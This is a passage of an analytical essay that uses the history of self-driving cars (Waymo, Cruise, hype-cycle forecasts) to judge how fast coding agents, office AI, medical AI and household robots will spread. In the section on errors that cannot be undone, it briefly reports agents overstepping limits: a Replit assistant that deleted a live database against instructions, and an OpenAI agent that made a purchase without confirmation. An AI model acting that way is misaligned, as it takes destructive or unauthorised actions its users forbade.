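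### *AI as Normal Technology*

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) also use self-driving cars as one example in *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will take decades to transform the economy. In slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates invention (new methods), innovation (products that use them) and diffusion (their spread through society). Each stage takes time, and developers use what they learn in later stages to improve the earlier ones.

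Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, quotes their comparison of driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improve through feedback. A better car can drive in more realistic conditions, where it collects better data, which engineers use to improve it again. AlphaZero surpassed every human player in about three hours, but for cars, Narayanan and Kapoor write, the process "took over two decades". Unlike a chess program, which can lose millions of games without hurting anyone, a car has to be shown to be safe before it can drive on each new street. Prospect reports that the two also blame the number of unusual situations on the road, which kept good demonstrations from becoming good products.

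The comparison is sound, but it supports only part of their conclusion. Two decades is roughly the time from the first desert race to the mid-2020s, and for most of it no company had a driverless car it trusted with the public. The delay is therefore good evidence that a dangerous product takes a long time to develop, but weaker evidence that it spreads slowly once finished, because Waymo's weekly rides grew 25-fold in the two years after May 2023.

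Their argument also depends on most valuable AI being more like the car than the chess program. Second Thoughts notes that believers in fast progress would dispute this, arguing that developers can improve some skills, such as programming, largely in the lab, and that an AI that became superhuman at programming might apply its general abilities to other fields. They might add that start-ups willing to ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, could force cautious competitors to hurry.

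### Timothy B. Lee and the case for recovery

The journalist Timothy B. Lee applied the hype cycle to self-driving cars in a December 2018 Ars Technica article, quoted by Currier (2018) in *The hype around driverless cars came crashing down in 2018*. In this model, from the consulting firm Gartner, a new technology climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations" and then falls into a "trough of disillusionment". People's views begin to match reality only after they have been too optimistic and then too pessimistic. At the time, even the leaders were growing pessimistic. SSTI's *The hype cycle of autonomous vehicles* (2019) reported that Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, had admitted that a car able to drive on any road in any conditions might never exist.

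Lee returned to the subject in 2023 with *The death of self-driving cars is greatly exaggerated*, published in his newsletter, Understanding AI. Uber, Lyft, Ford and Volkswagen had all given up by then, and he thought public opinion had become too pessimistic. Waymo and Cruise were already selling driverless rides, he argued, so they understood the remaining work far better than they had in 2018. A passenger who had filmed dozens of Waymo rides over three years also told him that the cars had steadily improved. Lee expected significant expansion within a year or two, but warned that the companies might miss their own targets.

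| Expectation in Lee's 2023 article | What followed |
|---|---|
| Waymo: from 10,000 to 100,000 rides a week by summer 2024 | Reached in August 2024 |
| Cruise: $1 billion of revenue in 2025 | Stopped driverless service in October 2023; GM ended the robotaxi programme in December 2024 |
| Sam Abuelsamid, industry analyst: each company in 10 to 12 cities by the end of 2025 | Waymo in five, Cruise in none |
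| Lee: significant expansion within a year or two | True of Waymo, false of Cruise |

Lee was right that the technology would recover, but half of his evidence came from Cruise, which had only months left as a driverless service. His caveats hold up well. He worried that the high cost of these projects would push companies into difficult places too early, and that even one death would do immense damage. Cruise lost its permits after a crash in which nobody died. He also suspected that the companies avoided freeways because a confused car cannot simply stop at high speed, and freeways are where Waymo had its worst trouble in 2026. Lee reminded his readers that he had been too hopeful in 2018, when he wrote about Waymo's order for 62,000 minivans and took it as a sign of large-scale deployment. Waymo's whole fleet in November 2026 was about one-fifteenth of that number.

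The Cruise crash made the pessimists more confident. In December 2023 Naked Capitalism's *Self Driving Cars Hit the Wall* (2023) quoted the transport writer Christian Wolmar, who called driverless cars the greatest test of AI and said it had "failed miserably". DSHR's Blog (2024) argued that the public would hear only about the crashes driverless cars caused, never the ones they prevented, and that this problem could not be overcome. Waymo was already carrying paying passengers in two cities when Wolmar said this, and its rides have multiplied since. Both critics relied on the failures of Uber and Cruise, which did not show that Waymo would also fail. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI hype, was more careful. He thought the industry might face a winter if Alphabet gave up on Waymo, but still expected driverless cars to come eventually.

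### Why the hype cycle is a poor forecast

The hype cycle seems to fit the history of self-driving cars, but it would have fitted almost any outcome. Robohub's *Robocar year in review for 2018* used the model to explain why so many people were disappointed in a year of good progress. A year later, 4brad's *Robocars 2019 Year In Review* described the slowdown as something the model had "always anticipated". In January 2024, DSHR's Blog still placed driverless cars in the trough and said nobody knew whether they would climb out. The model gives no length for the trough, so even ten years of disappointment could not count against it.

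The curve also leaves out the technologies that never recovered. Second Thoughts lists the Segway, virtual reality and 3D printers as heavily promoted products that have more or less fizzled so far. Examples drawn only from technologies now in common use will all be ones that survived their disappointments. To forecast with the curve, one would need to know what share of technologies in the trough later recovered and how long they took. Even among driverless cars, the programmes of Uber, Lyft, Argo AI and Cruise did not recover. Lee's 2023 forecast did better than the curve could have because he looked at which companies were already running cars without drivers and whether those cars were improving.

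Lee himself has since used the same history as a reason for caution. In January 2025, he wrote in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (Lee, 2025) that the mood in the AI industry felt a lot like the mood in self-driving in 2018, when Waymo announced plans to buy up to 62,000 minivans.

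## Which causes of the delay apply to other kinds of AI?

### How long was the delay?

The delay lasted from six to forty years, depending on which events mark its start and end. Carnegie Mellon University's *Autonomous “Self-Driving” Vehicles* dates the first Navlab, a vehicle carrying racks of computers, laser scanners and colour cameras, to 1986. The university's team won DARPA's street race in 2007, and Karpathy took his flawless ride in a self-driving car in about 2014. Waymo's public service covered only 50 square miles of the Phoenix area when it opened in October 2020, according to Carscoops. Waymo served 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

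| Start | Years to public driverless rides (2020) | Years to service in 14 cities (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 1986: first Navlab | 34 | 40 |
| 1995: Navlab 5 crosses the United States | 25 | 31 |
| 2007: DARPA street race | 13 | 19 |
| 2014: Karpathy's ride | 6 | 12 |

The early years of self-driving research include the time spent developing basic sensing and computing. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Navlab 5*, the car's computer steered for all but 50 miles of a 2,850-mile trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego in 1995, while two researchers worked the throttle and brake. One of them, Dean Pomerleau, later told the university that the team had expected fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years, or by 2015 at the latest. It reached Phoenix in 2020, only five years after that.

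Counting from 2014 is probably the most useful for other AI, because someone who watches an agent complete an impressive task today is in much the same position as Karpathy was after his ride. From that date, it took six years to get a small service and twelve to get a large one. Whether a similar wait is likely for other systems depends on whether the same causes of delay apply to them.

### Errors that cannot be undone

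Nobody can reverse a fatal crash, so companies could not let their cars learn from crashes on public roads. They paid for safety drivers for years, and Cruise lost its permits after one crash. Household robots have the same problem, since a machine strong enough to lift an adult can also injure someone.

Mistakes can also be dangerous when AI gives medical advice that people act on directly. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool the company Epic built to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The tool was not a language model, but a missed case is equally dangerous with any kind of software.

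Most programming errors are easy to undo because programmers keep earlier versions of their code. Errors can be harder to undo when an agent can change live systems. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an assistant made by the company Replit that deleted a working database despite instructions not to. It also cites two failures closer to office work, in which an OpenAI agent bought something without its user's confirmation and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. An employer can prevent some of these failures by not letting an agent delete files or spend money, but a carmaker can't restrict a car in the same way, because any car that can drive can also hit someone.

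### Safety on rare events

A fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. The same formula works for other systems. Suppose a hospital wants 95% confidence that an AI gives dangerous advice less than once in 10,000 answers. It needs a clean record over

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000 answers.

If a doctor takes ten minutes to check each answer, checking them all takes 5,000 hours, or about a month of work for thirty doctors. The test is expensive but much more practical than the one for cars, and it need not put patients at risk.

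Making the test realistic is difficult, and even thirty thousand cases would prove very little if they tested the wrong thing. One input to Epic's tool was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In the test data, this helped the tool identify patients whose sepsis doctors had already recognised, but a warning is useful only before then.

Software is easier to test. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it an exception among the uses of AI agents, because a program can check the output and mistakes show up quickly. In law, a qualified person has to check the work, and long-range plans have no known right answer to check against. Much office work is closer to law than to software. Even in software, automatic tests find only the faults they were written to find, and code with a security flaw can pass all of them.

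Household robots are most like cars in this respect. Simulation helps, and models are improving at it quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test, up from 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. But developers would still have to find out what goes wrong in real kitchens with children and pets.

### Building each car

Waymo can't add many rides without adding cars. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each city: more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in San Antonio and Denver. With the same number of machines, household robots would probably reach people even more slowly, because most would serve one home, while a robotaxi gives about 18 rides a day to different people.

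Coding agents, office assistants and medical chatbots avoid this problem because copies of a model are cheap, but they still need chips and electricity. Evans says in his May 2026 slides that the four biggest technology companies planned $700 billion of capital spending for the year, and that demand is far ahead of supply, with a backlog of several years for power outside China. But the same data centre can serve programmers and hospitals at different times of day. Evans also estimates that models become 50 to 100 times more efficient to run each year, and no carmaker can cut the cost of a car that fast. A shortage of computing power could slow all of these uses at once, but probably by less than the need to build millions of vehicles slows self-driving cars.

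### Permission place by place

Driverless cars need approval wherever they operate, but this now seems to hold Waymo back less than it did. In August 2026 California's utilities commission approved an expansion covering 18 counties. Waymo's filings for that quarter list 6,298 census tracts, up from 1,796, according to Hubbard. The company said it would open the new areas gradually, so it had permission to operate in most of these areas before it offered rides there. Opening a city has also become quicker. Waymo began admitting riders in San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, and Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced on 14 October that anyone there could book. In Phoenix, where the cars still had safety drivers at first, going from a few hundred invited customers to the general public took 22 months.

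Coding agents and most office work need no such licence, but each employer has to decide what an agent may see and do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, and that privacy concerns limit what it will share with AI companies, so developers may have to adapt their products to one organisation after another. This resembles Waymo's progress from city to city, except that thousands of employers can do the work at the same time.

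Medical software can face strict regulation, but the US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices nationwide. Household robots would presumably also need to meet national product standards rather than win over each town. A product with formal permission can still meet public resistance. In his interview with Patel, Karpathy asked what the equivalent of people putting traffic cones on Waymo's cars would be for other AI.

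### Working without a human check

The most important difference between cars and most other AI may be that Waymo had no profitable product until it could remove the safety driver, because a taxi with a safety driver costs more to run than an ordinary taxi. Waymo still depends on remote assistance, and Hubbard found that the amount of help its California cars needed grew in proportion to their mileage from the second to the third quarter of 2026.

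A coding agent can be useful much earlier, because a programmer can review its work before anyone runs it. Karpathy expects something similar in call centres. He imagines AI handling 80% of the calls and passing the rest to people, each of whom supervises five AIs.

Checking becomes a burden when tasks are long. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives the arithmetic. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, it completes E steps without an error with probability p^E. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps only 36.6% of the time, and at 95% only 0.6%. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch above R, a human has to check the work every

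k = ⌊log R / log p⌋

steps. For a 90% chance, that means every 10 steps if the agent is 99% reliable and every 105 steps if it is 99.9% reliable. The paper concludes that the frequency of checks falls only logarithmically as agents improve, but by its own formula each further nine cuts the number of checks about tenfold. The model also leaves out agents that notice and correct their own mistakes, which they can often do in programming by running tests.

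Doctors can check an AI's suggestions, so AI can spread as an assistant long before it is fit to replace them. A patient using a chatbot alone usually can't check its answers. Patel, who said he was speculating, suggested that if AI did 99% of a radiologist's job, the person doing the last 1% would become extremely valuable because the rest of the work would have to wait for them. A household robot could work while its owner watches, but then it wouldn't save the owner much time.

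| Cause of the delay | Coding agents | Office work | Medical advice | Household robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors can kill or cannot be undone | Only in live systems | Seldom | Yes | Yes |
| Safety depends on rare events | Partly; tests are cheap | Partly; people must judge | Yes, but easier to test than driving | Yes |
| Each unit must be built | No | No | No | Yes |
| Permission comes place by place | No | By employer | By product | Mostly by product |
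| Must work without a human check | No | Usually not | Only without a doctor | Mostly yes |

At least four of the five causes of the delay also apply to household robots, so the record of driverless cars is a reasonable guide to their deployment. It is a poor guide to coding agents, because hardly any of the causes apply to them.

### What agents can do and how much people use them

Progress on office work has been much faster than the car precedent would suggest. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, mostly for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each AI agent received the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to the professional's.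 In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the 230 projects that the researchers keep private for scoring. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, about twice the score of the next best model in Anthropic's table.

A freelance agent that succeeds 41% of the time can be worth using if the client can tell good work from bad, whereas a robotaxi that completed 41% of its trips would be worthless. If checking a project that would take a professional 11.5 hours takes one hour, the agent saves an average of 0.413 × 11.5 − 1 ≈ 3.7 hours of professional work per attempt, not counting the cost of running it. If checking took five hours, the client would lose time on average.

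The index is still easier than many jobs because it excludes physical work, projects that require talking to people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. An agent could score 100% and still be unable to replace an employee who spends half the week in meetings.

Many people use generative AI, but most use it lightly. In his May 2026 slides, Evans reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, of whom only 5% pay. At least 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, which is under three a day. His survey charts show that more American adults and teenagers use chatbots weekly than daily, and he finds the same gap at work. An earlier study cited by Narayanan and Kapoor found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

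None of the five causes explains this gap very well. Chatbots are available almost everywhere, and most questions people ask them are not dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the gap to the time it takes people and organisations to change how they work. They offer a better precedent, electricity, which took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and methods around it. Passengers hardly have to change anything to take a robotaxi, so we can learn little about this kind of delay from driverless cars.

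Programming is the main exception. It already has good tools for reviewing changes, and Evans lists it among the first uses to succeed. His usage figures mostly describe 2025, before agents could do much of the work in the Remote Labor Index. People may use the newer agents more intensively, but his slides are too old to show it.

### High stakes and faster research

People who see self-driving cars as a warning can reply that the most valuable uses of AI are high-stakes ones, which need very high reliability, just as driving does. American aviation regulators, for example, aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Rabanser, Narayanan and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Among other things, they measured whether agents gave the same result when they repeated a task, coped with small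 changes to it and could predict when they were likely to fail.

The finding is a good reason not to let agents work unsupervised in hospitals or power stations, but it does not show that agents cannot reach the nines of reliability. One of the measures, consistency, is (2p − 1)² for a task that an agent completes with probability p. An agent that always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that improves from always failing to succeeding half the time therefore becomes less consistent by this measure, and its score returns towards 1 only as it approaches success every time. The study also predates Fable 5.2.

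Another objection to the comparison is that AI can speed up its own development. AI models now do part of the research that produces their successors, whereas a better robotaxi only collects more data for its engineers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that superintelligence could follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, though she calls this a naive extrapolation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*,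 that AI will surpass teams of the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows it down.

Faster research shortens only the part of a delay that research causes. If a product would take T years, of which a fraction f is research, and AI makes the research s times as fast, the new wait is

T × (f/s + 1 − f).

Doubling the speed of research would shorten a ten-year wait by an amount that depends on how much of the wait is research. If research is 90% of it, as it might be for a coding agent, the wait falls to 5.5 years. If research is 30%, as it might be for a medical device that needs long trials, the wait falls only to 8.5 years, and even infinitely fast research would leave seven. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this limit when they argue that AI's effects would still be gradual if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

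This argument works less well for AI research. Researchers can throw away a failed experiment, repeat it thousands of times and check many results automatically, without needing a city's permission. They still need computing power, but AI research is among the least like driving of the jobs AI might take over. AI could therefore transform its own development quickly while hospitals and homes adopt it slowly.
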